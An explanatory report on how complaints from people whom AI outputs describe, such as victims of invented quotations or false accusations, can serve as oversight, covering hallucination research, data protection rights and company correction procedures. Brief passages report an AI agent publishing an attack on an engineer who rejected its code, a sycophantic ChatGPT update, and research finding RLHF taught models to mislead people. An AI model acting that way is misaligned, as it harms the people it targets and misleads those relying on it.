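# Complaints and Corrections from People Described by AI Outputs as a Source of Oversight

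## Who the affected third parties are and what their complaints can show

AI systems write about people, make pictures of them and help decide who gets a job or a loan. An affected third party is a person whom an AI output describes, depicts or judges and who did not ask for it, even if that person later finds the output by typing their own name into the system. Some of these people notice and report errors, and their complaints can serve as an oversight signal, meaning information about a deployed model's behaviour that its developer or a regulator can use to detect and correct faults. Developers already collect such signals from the users who receive the outputs and from experts whom they pay or appoint to assess them. The people described have first-hand knowledge of the facts, which users and experts usually lack.

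In 2023, someone pointed Reuben Binns, who researches machine learning and data protection at the University of Oxford, to an article about Hagrid, the Harry Potter character, and robot actors on a website called The Enlightened Mindset. The article quoted him, as "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge", on why a robot cannot convey emotion as well as a human actor. Binns did not recall speaking to the site or having heard of it. Binns and Edwards (2024) use the episode as the test case for a legal analysis in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. The technology news site Futurism had reported the quotation in June 2023, after finding thousands of articles on the same website. Most showed signs of machine writing, and some had made-up attributions to other academics. The model that produced the text is unknown, but Binns and Edwards assume for simplicity,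 without proof, that it was ChatGPT.

Each party to this error had only some of the information needed to find and fix it. A reader of the page could not tell that the quotation was false, because the sentence is sensible, the expert exists, and the page did not attribute the text to an AI. The model's developer may have kept a record of the prompt and the reply, but that record would not show that the quotation was invented, and the developer had no reason to visit the website. Binns knew without any research that the quotation was not his, but he did not know the model, its version or the prompt, which a developer would need to fix the error. An expert on robots would have been no better than an ordinary reader at spotting the false quotation, because only the attribution was wrong. Binns told Futurism that he "kind of" agreed with the sentence itself.

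Professional editors can miss the same fault. On 13 February 2026 the technology publication Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had attacked in a published post after he rejected its code. The story included quotations that supposedly came from Shambaugh's blog. He had never written them, as he explained in a post quoted by Techdirt. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the publication took the story down two days after it appeared. Anyone could have checked the quotations against the blog, but it was Shambaugh who did.

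### Where false statements about people come from

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The trained model writes a reply by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from those probabilities, without looking up the people it describes. Many products now add a search step and have the model summarise the results, but Binns and Edwards point out that the summary can still be inaccurate and draw on what the model learned in training.

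In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of first author Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. Three popular chatbots also gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and build a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

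err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_iiv is its rate of mistakes on the test, and δ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ tends to be small after the first stage of training. If the training text gives no clue to someone's birthday, the model does little better than chance on the test, err_iiv comes close to one half, and almost every date it produces will be wrong. A related result concerns facts that occur only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage.

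Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. In a plain-language post about the paper, OpenAI wrote that its GPT-5 model invents facts much less often than earlier models but still does so.

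These results suggest that people rarely mentioned on the web face the greatest risk. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measured how strongly 15 models associated 200 individuals with true facts about them. The associations were stronger in larger models and for people with a larger presence on the web. If a system answers a question about someone the web mentions only once or twice, it is therefore likely to be guessing. Readers and paid assessors will also have the least information for checking that answer.

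### User ratings and expert labels

A user rating is a judgement, such as a thumbs up or down, from the person who received the output. An expert label is a judgement from a qualified person paid or appointed to assess it. Developers use both to train the model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) outlines the most common method, in which people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they prefer, and the second model's scores steer the training of the first. Developers also use people's judgements to decide whether a new version is fit for release.

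OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users and expert testers disagreed. For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the scores that guide training. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the testers had noticed a problem that did not show up in its measurements. Neither the users nor the testers were in a position to notice a false statement about someone outside the conversation.

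Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a new colleague, and it can either invent a smooth biography, with dates, degrees and a previous employer, or admit that it has little reliable information. The biography looks more helpful, and the user has no reason to rate it poorly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer on plant care, elementary physics or the dose of a medicine. Participants barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy an average of 3.78 and 3.63 respectively on a five-point scale. After the researchers revealed which answers were wrong, trust in those answers fell by 1.4 points among participants who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence. None of the answers concerned a person, but an invented career is harder to check than an answer to an elementary physics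 question.

Users who know something about a subject may still be misled. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt familiar with a topic, did worse when its answer was wrong. Real expertise can help. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a user who knew Italian comics well and questioned a chatbot until it made something up, while two other users in their sample chose the answer with the most mistakes. Training on such choices can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing without making the model right more often.

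### Statements, images and decisions

A statement about a person is the simplest kind of output to complain about, because it is usually either true or false and the person often knows which.

With images, it may also be unclear whether the output asserts anything. A realistic picture of a politician at an event that never took place works much like a false statement, and the politician knows the event never happened. An obvious caricature does not assert that an event happened, so a complaint about it is more likely to concern consent or dignity than accuracy. Binns and Edwards acknowledge that deepfakes (realistic synthetic images) can be libellous but confine their analysis to text, partly because defences of parody or satire are less likely to arise there.

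Decisions and scores are harder for the affected person to judge. A rejected applicant can recognise a wrong degree or a missing job in the data behind a score, but she cannot see how the system would have scored the same application under another name. Researchers can test this by changing only the name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites work by Nghiem and colleagues, who ran hundreds of thousands of employment prompts and found that hiring and salary recommendations varied with the applicant's name even when qualifications were identical. One applicant's complaint can therefore expose faulty data, but it will seldom reveal unequal treatment.

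### What people know about themselves

People are well placed to check some facts about themselves, such as their date of birth, their employer and whether a court has convicted them. Binns and Edwards describe several cases in which chatbots got such facts wrong. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned that it had named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. In the United States, a chatbot merged a technology expert called Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. The account of the terrorist's crimes was accurate, so checking the crimes alone would have revealed no error, but the expert could tell immediately that they were not his.

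People who complain about an AI output may know the truth and still misreport it, as when someone with a conviction denies having one. This matters less when a document can settle the question, as a court file can for a criminal record, or a birth certificate or employer's letter can for other facts. The company can use the complaint to identify which claim to check, then check it against the document.

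Such a document rarely exists when the dispute is about what someone did. ChatGPT generated a claim that Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had committed sexual harassment. According to Binns and Edwards, the claim apparently had no substance. Turley knows better than anyone what he did, but a developer can learn very little from a denial alone, because a guilty person would also deny it. The subject of a claim about reputation is not even the best witness, because reputation consists of what other people think.

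Some complaints do not allege an error. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) recounts the case of Mario Costeja González, who searched for his own name on Google, found a newspaper notice about himself, and wanted it removed. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must remove such results on request, subject to a balance with other interests. A right to have information removed is different from a finding that the information was wrong, so a developer who counted every such request as a model error would end up "correcting" true statements.

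### Data protection rights

Binns and Edwards count more than 120 jurisdictions with data protection laws. The most important here is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A data subject need not be a customer, so people have rights against a company whose chatbot they have never used, if that company is processing data about them.

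| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | The controller must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. |
| Article 15, access | People can ask whether a controller processes data about them, obtain the data and learn the purpose of the processing. |
| Article 16, rectification | People can require the controller to put inaccurate data about them right. |
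| Article 17, erasure | People can require deletion on certain grounds, with exceptions for freedom of expression and some public interests. |
| Article 77, complaint | People can complain to a data protection regulator if they believe that the processing of their data breaks the law. |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the controller usually has one month to act on an erasure request, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. People often make an access request first, because they need to know what an organisation holds about them before they can dispute it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained under Article 77 in 2025, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his own children.

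Regulators and scholars disagree about whether these rights apply to the model itself. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection regulator, argues that a language model stores no personal data. Training splits a name such as Mia Müller into fragments and turns them into numbers that record general patterns of language, which the regulator says removes the link to any individual. It doubts that extracting training text from a model proves otherwise, because such attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal. On this view, people can demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but the accuracy principle does not apply to the model. Binns and Edwards reply that "Müller" is a single token in some of OpenAI's models, and that its numerical representation changes with the surrounding words,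 so it can distinguish one Müller from another. They add that encrypted files also hold personal data, though nobody can read them directly. HmbBfDI had anticipated this last point, arguing that a key restores an encrypted text in full but no key restores a training set. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) sides with Binns and Edwards, and Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The technical evidence favours Binns and Edwards wherever a model dependably repeats a fact about one identifiable person. They concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence, for whom a model can only combine common patterns of names. Both sides accept that people can object to an output, but it remains unsettled whether the law can require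 a company to change the model that produced it.

### Four measures of a signal

Precision is the share of complaints that are correct, and coverage is the share of real errors that lead to a complaint. If a chatbot makes 1,000 false statements about people in a month, and the company receives 20 complaints, of which 15 are correct and concern 15 different statements, precision is 75 per cent and coverage is 1.5 per cent. The company can measure precision by checking the 20 complaints. It can't work out coverage from the complaints alone, because it also needs an estimate of how many errors nobody reported. Binns was able to make his correct objection only because somebody showed him the page.

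A signal is resistant to manipulation if it is hard to use it to remove a true statement or insert a false one. This deserves particular attention with complaints because the person complaining may gain a good deal from a kinder version of their own biography, while a user rarely gains anything from misjudging a stranger's.

The last measure is how much effort a correction takes, including the complainant's effort and the company's work in checking the claim, and how long it takes to correct an error after it appears. Shambaugh got a false story withdrawn in two days. The article about Hagrid dates from January 2023, and when Futurism reported on it in June, Binns could say exactly what was wrong with it but not which developer to tell.

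## How people find out what a model says about them

Binns learned of the invented quotation attributed to him because someone came across it on a public website. But most chatbot answers appear only on the screen of the user who asked, and nobody sends a copy to the person they describe.

A person can ask a model about herself, but she may not get the answer that other people got. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. Replies are partly random, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter them. Many people share a name, and adding a town or occupation to identify one of them can push the model towards a stereotype. Developers also replace their models, and a chatbot that searches the web will answer differently when the search returns different pages. Such a check is therefore evidence only of the model's output at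 that moment.

Someone who checks what a model says about her with web browsing on could miss an error that users see with it off. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5-Thinking model on writing biographies of notable people, the hallucination rate (the rate of invented facts) was 1.0 per cent with browsing and 3.7 per cent without. The figures appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the report of a three-year inquiry into ChatGPT by four Canadian regulators.

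### How many queries it takes

Suppose a false claim about someone appears in 2 per cent of the answers to questions about her. One query misses it with probability 0.98. If the answers are independent of one another, ten queries all miss it with probability 0.98^10, so her chance of finding it is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance she needs enough queries, n, to bring 0.98^n down to 0.05. That gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, which means 149 queries.

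| Share of answers containing the claim | Chance of finding it in 10 queries | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

The number in the last column is roughly three divided by the rate, so the errors that remain in a better model are harder for their subjects to find. If an update cuts the rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, far fewer users see the false claim, but the person it concerns now needs about 3,000 queries to be fairly sure of seeing it. At that rate, if 10,000 people ask about a local politician, about ten will still see the false claim.

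The chance of a false claim depends on how the question is worded, so real answers are not independent in this way. Suppose one of ten common wordings produces the claim in 20 per cent of answers and the other nine never do. If people use all ten equally often, the overall rate is still 2 per cent. Asking once with each wording gives a 20 per cent chance of finding the claim. Picking one wording at random and repeating it ten times gives only about 9 per cent, and with nine of the ten wordings even 149 repetitions would find nothing. It is therefore better to vary the question before repeating it. Finding nothing in one version of a model is also poor evidence of what users will read once the developer releases a new one.

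### Asking, hearing from others and monitoring services

Arve Hjalmar Holmen found the false murder story by asking ChatGPT who he was. Few people ask a chatbot about themselves 149 times, so asking usually works only when an error is frequent or the person is lucky. Someone who asks from her own account may also get an answer influenced by what the chatbot has stored from her earlier conversations, which a stranger would not get.

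Friends, colleagues and customers can together ask a chatbot many more questions about a person than that person can alone. If 500 people ask about a dentist in a year, and 2 per cent of the answers falsely say that she lost her licence, about ten people will read the claim. She hears of it only if one of them doubts it or is bold enough to mention it. A prospective patient who believes it will probably book elsewhere. Asking the chatbot to confirm the claim may not help a reader who doubts it. In tests by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners, ChatGPT wrongly connected an academic with a research project, then confirmed the claim when the testers asked about it.

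A monitoring service can question models automatically. Feedbagel's *Are You in the Weights?* describes a website that submits a name to many models at once, groups their replies and reports how strongly the models recognise the person. Recognition is different from accuracy. A model can identify the right person but attach a false accusation to them, or fail to recognise a name and still generate a fictitious career for it. A service would be more useful to an affected third party if it kept the full answers, repeated the questions after each new model release and showed what had changed.

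### Tools that audit a name

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a more careful tool for the browser, called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe). It adapts WikiMem, a method from Staufer's 2025 study that compares the probability a model gives to a true sentence ("Harry Potter's residence is Hogwarts") with the probabilities it gives to false ones ("Harry Potter's residence is Spain"). WikiMem needed adapting because companies that sell access to chatbots do not let outsiders score arbitrary sentences this way.

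A user of LMP2 types in her full name, picks three features from a list of 50, such as occupation or place of birth, and enters the true answers. For each feature, the tool has up to five differently worded sentences. It cuts the true answer to its first two letters, so "Jane Doe lives in Stuttgart" becomes "Jane Doe lives in St", and makes 20 more versions with random letters in place of "St". The model then completes the last word of each version. With five sentences and one true answer, this takes 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 queries. The tool discounts completions that are also likely for an anonymous "this person", ranks the rest mainly by how often they occur, and shows the top five with a confidence score, which is high when the completions converge on one value.

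Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on eight models, using 100 famous people and 100 made-up names. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people, as it should be if the method picks up something about the individual. But high confidence did not guarantee a right answer, so a user who took the score as a measure of truth would be misled. For example, several models kept returning "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a telephone number.

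They then gave the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, to 303 residents of 19 EU countries. Participants judged 45 per cent of the top guesses correct. For 11 of the 50 features, including sex or gender, sexual orientation, native language and eye colour, the model was right at least 60 per cent of the time, although three of those 11 results are based on ten or fewer participants. The model did much worse on the facts that would make up a professional biography. It got the occupation right for 2 of the 30 people who checked it, and the employer for 1 of 7. This may be partly because the tool tends to cut an answer of several words down to one.

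The model probably inferred some of the right answers from the person's name. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4 per cent among those who thought it did not. The model may also have learned some facts from text about the person, since accuracy was 60.8 per cent for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2 per cent for other facts. Staufer and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether the model inferred a particular answer or learned it.

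LMP2's chief weakness for finding false claims is that the user has to know where to look. The tool asks for single words about listed features, so it can turn up a wrong employer or birthplace but not a murder story. Criminal convictions are on the list, but only 3 of the 303 participants chose them. In a separate survey, 155 people worried most about telephone number, residence and medical condition, yet fewer than 3 per cent of the tool's users tested telephone number or medical condition. Staufer and Morehouse add that their queries went directly to the model, bypassing some of the consumer product's filters, so the results do not show how often a claim comes up in ordinary use.

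A suspicious result is still a reason to ask the chatbot about it in plain language and keep a record. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted wanted future versions of the tool to log the date, the model version, the exact prompts, the number of queries and how stable the answer was. A developer would need much the same information to reproduce the fault. Of the people surveyed, 60 per cent said they would use such a tool, and 72 per cent of those who used it wanted models to erase or correct generated content about them.

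### Asking the company for the data

People can also use the law to ask a company what data it holds about them. Individuals can learn very little from public documents. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that weak transparency rules make it hard for people to learn whether AI developers use their data, and that California's training-data law, in force since 2026, requires only high-level summaries.

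Early attempts to find out through data requests were discouraging. In February 2023 Peter Breunig sent OpenAI a request under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) to learn how the company treated personal data in its training sets. *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* (Breunig, 2023) reports that the exchange lasted 101 days without really settling the request. In 2024 the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy and its partners described a wider test in which researchers asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, for all the data about the requester used to build their models. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the replies addressed the request for training data.

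The Canadian inquiry gives the fullest account of what happens inside OpenAI. It examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began, and found two quite different procedures.

The first is for people with an account. A user requests and confirms a data export in the settings, and OpenAI emails her a link, valid for 24 hours, to a compressed folder. The folder holds her conversations, her email address, an identifier assigned by OpenAI, and details such as the title and time of each chat. The regulators found the files, which had names like "model_comparisons.json", hard to read and could not tell whether the folder was complete. The folder did not list any third parties who might have received the data or indicate whether OpenAI had held anything back. OpenAI's support team would look at a user's case only if she was dissatisfied and followed up by email or through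 the privacy portal.

None of this helps an affected third party much. She may have no account to export data from, and even if she does, the export contains only her own chats, while the false claim is in someone else's. A company could in principle search stored conversations for her name, but that would mean going through other people's private chats.

The second procedure covers the training data. OpenAI told the regulators that it hands over only information it can verifiably tie to the requester and nobody else, in particular through an email address or telephone number. It said it could make limited searches for other specific, verifiable identifiers, but gave no examples. If it cannot link a person to the material in this way, perhaps because she has a common name, it tells her only whether her name appears in the training data.

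OpenAI gave several reasons, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada records:

- The training data has no index by person. Each search needs a purpose-built procedure and a good deal of computing power.
- Many people share a name, and the company cannot tell with reasonable certainty and effort which of them a passage concerns.
- The words next to a name or number may be about somebody else, so releasing the passage could expose that person's data.

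These difficulties are real, and the last one protects other people. But searching by email address or telephone number is a poor way to find the texts that matter most here. It will find a contact page or a leaked customer list. Newspaper reports of trials seldom print a witness's email address, so the search would miss an article that might lead a model to say wrongly that the witness was convicted. Telling someone called John Smith only that his name appears is almost useless, because so many people share it.

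The regulators found that OpenAI had broken the access rules of all four laws in both procedures. The federal office nevertheless treated the matter as conditionally resolved. It accepted that a new filter, which masks private information before training, lowers the risk. It also reasoned that information OpenAI cannot connect with an individual may not be that person's personal information. This argument is sound for the old text, but it does little to help someone whose name and home town a chatbot puts next to a false claim. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised in return to make its exports easier to understand and to explain how users can challenge them, both within six months of the report of 6 May 2026.

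In its policy on training data, Anthropic also offers a right of access, but warns that such rights are limited and that acting on them for training data is complex.

### How completely organisations reply

Companies outside AI also give incomplete answers or none at all. *Let My Data Go* (2026), a paper on data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), reviews earlier tests in which between 55 and 93 per cent of popular websites and businesses replied to researchers' access requests. When another team wrote to every registered data broker, over 40 per cent did not respond. Replies can also be incomplete. The paper cites a study of 109 Android app developers that found serious under-reporting of the information they collected.

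Large companies with efficient data export systems do better on speed than on content. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, compared major online services' 2023 responses with the services' privacy policies and with exports from 2018. None of the services met every legal requirement. An audit of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), called on the platforms to add the purpose of processing, the retention periods and the names of recipients. The audit covered only what the platforms chose to share, so it could not show what they had left out.

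Following up on a data request helps if the person still has a working way to contact the company. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), researchers helped content moderators request their data from their employers, with up to three follow-up letters when an answer fell short. One employer, Teleperformance, sent a new procedure with a broken link, which left the worker with only the original form, tied to a no-reply address.

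Proving identity is another obstacle. *Let My Data Go* describes an experiment in which researchers made requests using only an IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet. Every company refused because it could not verify who was asking. Customers and employees can usually supply an account or staff number, but people who appear in scraped web text have no such number and can often supply only a name.

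### Training data and what a model will say

Even if OpenAI gave a person every passage about her in its training data, she would still not know what ChatGPT generates about her. The model does not look up those passages when it answers, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that the model's learned word patterns can produce false statements.

People can't reliably find out what a model says about them by checking what has been written about them. News reports that correctly described Brian Hood as the whistleblower would have put his name close to words such as "bribery" and "guilty" many times. He could have read every report, found no mistake and had no warning that a chatbot would name him as a culprit. A training set may also contain a false accusation from an obscure forum that the model never repeats.

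An opinion piece published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, goes further. It argues that data rights over training sets will not bring people material protection, because deleting a passage has no effect on models already trained and no guaranteed effect on later ones. For oversight, that conclusion is a little too strong. If a page in the training data makes the same false claim as the model, it is a useful lead. Its publisher can correct it and the developer can look for copies, but the person has to discover the model's false answer first.

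### Decisions and the right to an explanation

Access works better for automated decisions. A refused loan or a closed account is a single event, and the person knows it happened. The organisation has, or should have, the input data and the result. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran an automated check on her. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her the information the GDPR requires, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The question of what information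 she was entitled to went to the EU Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

The court ruled on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. MLex (2025) reports that the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling the person how much different data would have changed the result may be. For someone in CK's position, that is the most useful thing to know, because it shows her which entry to check. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that a company claiming a trade secret must disclose it to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person may see.

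The right applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If a recruiter reads a chatbot's false biography of an applicant and rejects her, a human has made the decision, and the applicant may never learn that the biography existed.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions of this mixed kind. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those intended for recruitment and credit scoring, the person affected is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing, to December 2027 at the latest,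 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Article 86 is outside the chapter that would be delayed, but it relies on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems, so it is doubtful how much anyone could obtain under it during a postponement.

Ride-hailing drivers have tested the GDPR right hardest. From 2020, Uber and Ola drivers, backed by a British drivers' union, sued in Amsterdam for their data and for an explanation of how the companies allocated rides, set pay and closed accounts. The district court rejected much of the claim in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed that result in April 2023. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the fraud allegations behind several account closures, but it failed to convince the court that their role was more than symbolic. After more than two years in court, those drivers had established that they were entitled to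 an explanation of why their accounts were closed. Ola had to give information about the fraud score it calculated for each driver.

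## How a company handles a correction request

Suppose a dentist learns from a patient that ChatGPT produced a false claim that she had lost her licence, and she asks OpenAI to correct it. According to the findings of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners, OpenAI checks that the information concerns her, tries to get the model to repeat the claim, assesses the case and, if it agrees with her, chooses a remedy. The company makes all of these decisions itself, largely on the material she sends in, so a valid request can fail because that material is incomplete.

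### Sending the request

The dentist can write by email or use OpenAI's online privacy portal, and she does not need an account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page, lists what she has to supply through the portal:

- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers
- links to the chats in which they appear
- precise reasons why the information is wrong or should go
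- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID
- an email address

The help page describes how to request a removal, but the dentist would rather have ChatGPT tell people that she is licensed. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers Britain, lets people ask for either a correction or a removal. But it says the company will consider the request in light of the "technical capabilities" of its models, so someone who asks for a correction may get a removal instead.

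A user can easily provide a chat link, but an affected third party will find it much harder. The dentist never saw the conversation, so she has to ask her patient for the link, and he may not want to share a chat that also describes his symptoms. If he has deleted it, she has to get the chatbot to repeat the claim. That could take well over a hundred attempts if the claim appears in 2 per cent of answers.

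### Proving whom the output is about

A passport proves the dentist's identity, but not that ChatGPT's answer was about her rather than another dentist of the same name. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it acts only when it can verify that the information relates to the requester. If it can't, because the name is common or nothing else in the text identifies her, it neither corrects nor blocks the information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* similarly warns the public that the company may not be able to fulfil a request if it cannot verify the relevant information.

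Nobody outside the company knows how many people this excludes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI provided no evidence of how often it manages to make the link, and said only that doing so is often a challenge. Deletion requests go through the same check, and the regulators concluded that verification for those requests "will often not be possible".

Requiring that information be tied to one person alone is likely to work worst in cases of mistaken identity. When a chatbot merged Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist, it produced a text that was partly about each man. A company with this requirement could refuse to act on such a text because it mixes two people, even though the mixing is the error.

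A company has good reasons to require strict proof. A rival practice could write in the dentist's name and ask OpenAI to remove her from its answers, so that patients no longer find her. Even a genuine request can do damage, because if OpenAI blocks the name John Smith for one man, ChatGPT may stop answering questions about every other John Smith.

How sure, then, should a company be before it acts? Let p be the probability that the output is about the requester, B the benefit of acting if it is, and H the harm of acting if it is not. Acting does more good than harm on average when

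p × B > (1 − p) × H

which means when p is greater than H / (B + H). If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct decision does good, the company should be more than 90 per cent sure. If the harm and the benefit are equal, anything above 50 per cent is enough.

The harm from mistaking one person for another depends on what the company does in response to the request. The harm is large when the company provides copies of training data, because it could give one person's private information to another, and when it blocks a common name. But one of OpenAI's newer remedies is to make ChatGPT search the web before it answers questions about the person who complained, and a mistake there does almost no harm to a namesake. OpenAI nevertheless described the same verification standard for correction requests as for access requests. A lower standard for the milder remedies would help people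 with common names and give impostors little to gain.

The regulators found that OpenAI's procedure for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke the correction rules of all four laws they enforce. The federal office then accepted that the company's newer measures, including web search and the masking of private details in training data, give people an adequate way to correct what appears in ChatGPT's answers. That seems generous, because those measures may reduce errors but do not make it easier for anyone to prove that an answer is about them. OpenAI's further commitments to the regulators also do not require it to count the people it turns away for lack of such proof.

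### Reproducing the claim

If the dentist passes the identity check, OpenAI uses the details she supplied to test whether the model produces the claim. This is reasonable, because she may have misunderstood her patient or he may have misread the answer. But a reviewer who asks only ten times will usually miss a claim that appears in 2 per cent of answers. The company may also have replaced the model since the patient asked his question.

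A failed test is therefore weak evidence against her and should not outweigh a link to a chat in which the claim appears. The link shows that ChatGPT produced the claim at least once. It also shows the question, so the reviewer can see whether the patient asked for a true account or an invented story.

### Deciding whether the claim is false

OpenAI next assesses the claim case by case. According to its help page, it judges accuracy on the information that comes with the request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It gives particular weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. The dentist can settle the matter with an entry in the official register of dentists.

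Jonathan Turley would have had no such document to disprove the false claim of sexual harassment. A company that waits for the requester to disprove such an accusation will leave some of the most harmful fabrications in place. It could instead check whether any published source supports the accusation. A web search takes seconds, and if it finds no serious allegation against a well-known professor, the model probably made it up.

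OpenAI lists nine factors it considers in removal requests, and accuracy is one of them. Others include the age and sensitivity of the information, its effect on the person, whether it comes from an official source, and whether the person was a child at the time. No single factor is decisive, but one strong factor can outweigh several others.

Weighing privacy against public access makes sense for true information, such as the old newspaper notice about Mario Costeja González, but much less sense for false information. Patients have a strong interest in knowing whether their dentist has a licence, which is a reason to correct a false answer rather than keep it. A company should therefore settle whether the claim is true first, and skip the weighing if it is false.

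If OpenAI agrees with the dentist, it may try to correct the model through further training. If that does not work, it puts her name or other verified details on a blocklist. Blocklisting her name can stop ChatGPT from answering any questions about her, which is a poor result for someone who wants patients to find her. She also has no easy way to check that a remedy has worked. If she asks ChatGPT ten times and does not see the claim, it could still appear in later answers, so her test would be as inconclusive as the reviewer's.

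### Public figures

A politician could use privacy requests to hide an embarrassing record, so OpenAI treats public figures differently. It told the Canadian regulators that it may refuse to remove information about public figures. It counts people as public figures if they are prominent online, which usually means having a Wikipedia page. The company tends to favour public access if the information is part of the person's public "persona", for instance because they have been vocal about it. OpenAI described this test for deletion requests, but it also considers whether someone is a public figure when it assesses a correction request.

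Having a Wikipedia page is a crude measure of public importance, though reviewers can check it quickly and will agree on the result. Someone may have a page because of a single event many years ago, while the head of a local hospital, whose decisions affect thousands of people, may have none. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners reported that they did not get enough evidence to judge whether the process was effective or appropriate.

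OpenAI's help page gives a broader test that doesn't depend on having a Wikipedia page. The test is whether the person has a public or professional role and whether the information relates to that role. The dentist has no Wikipedia page, but she has a professional role, and a claim about her licence plainly relates to it.

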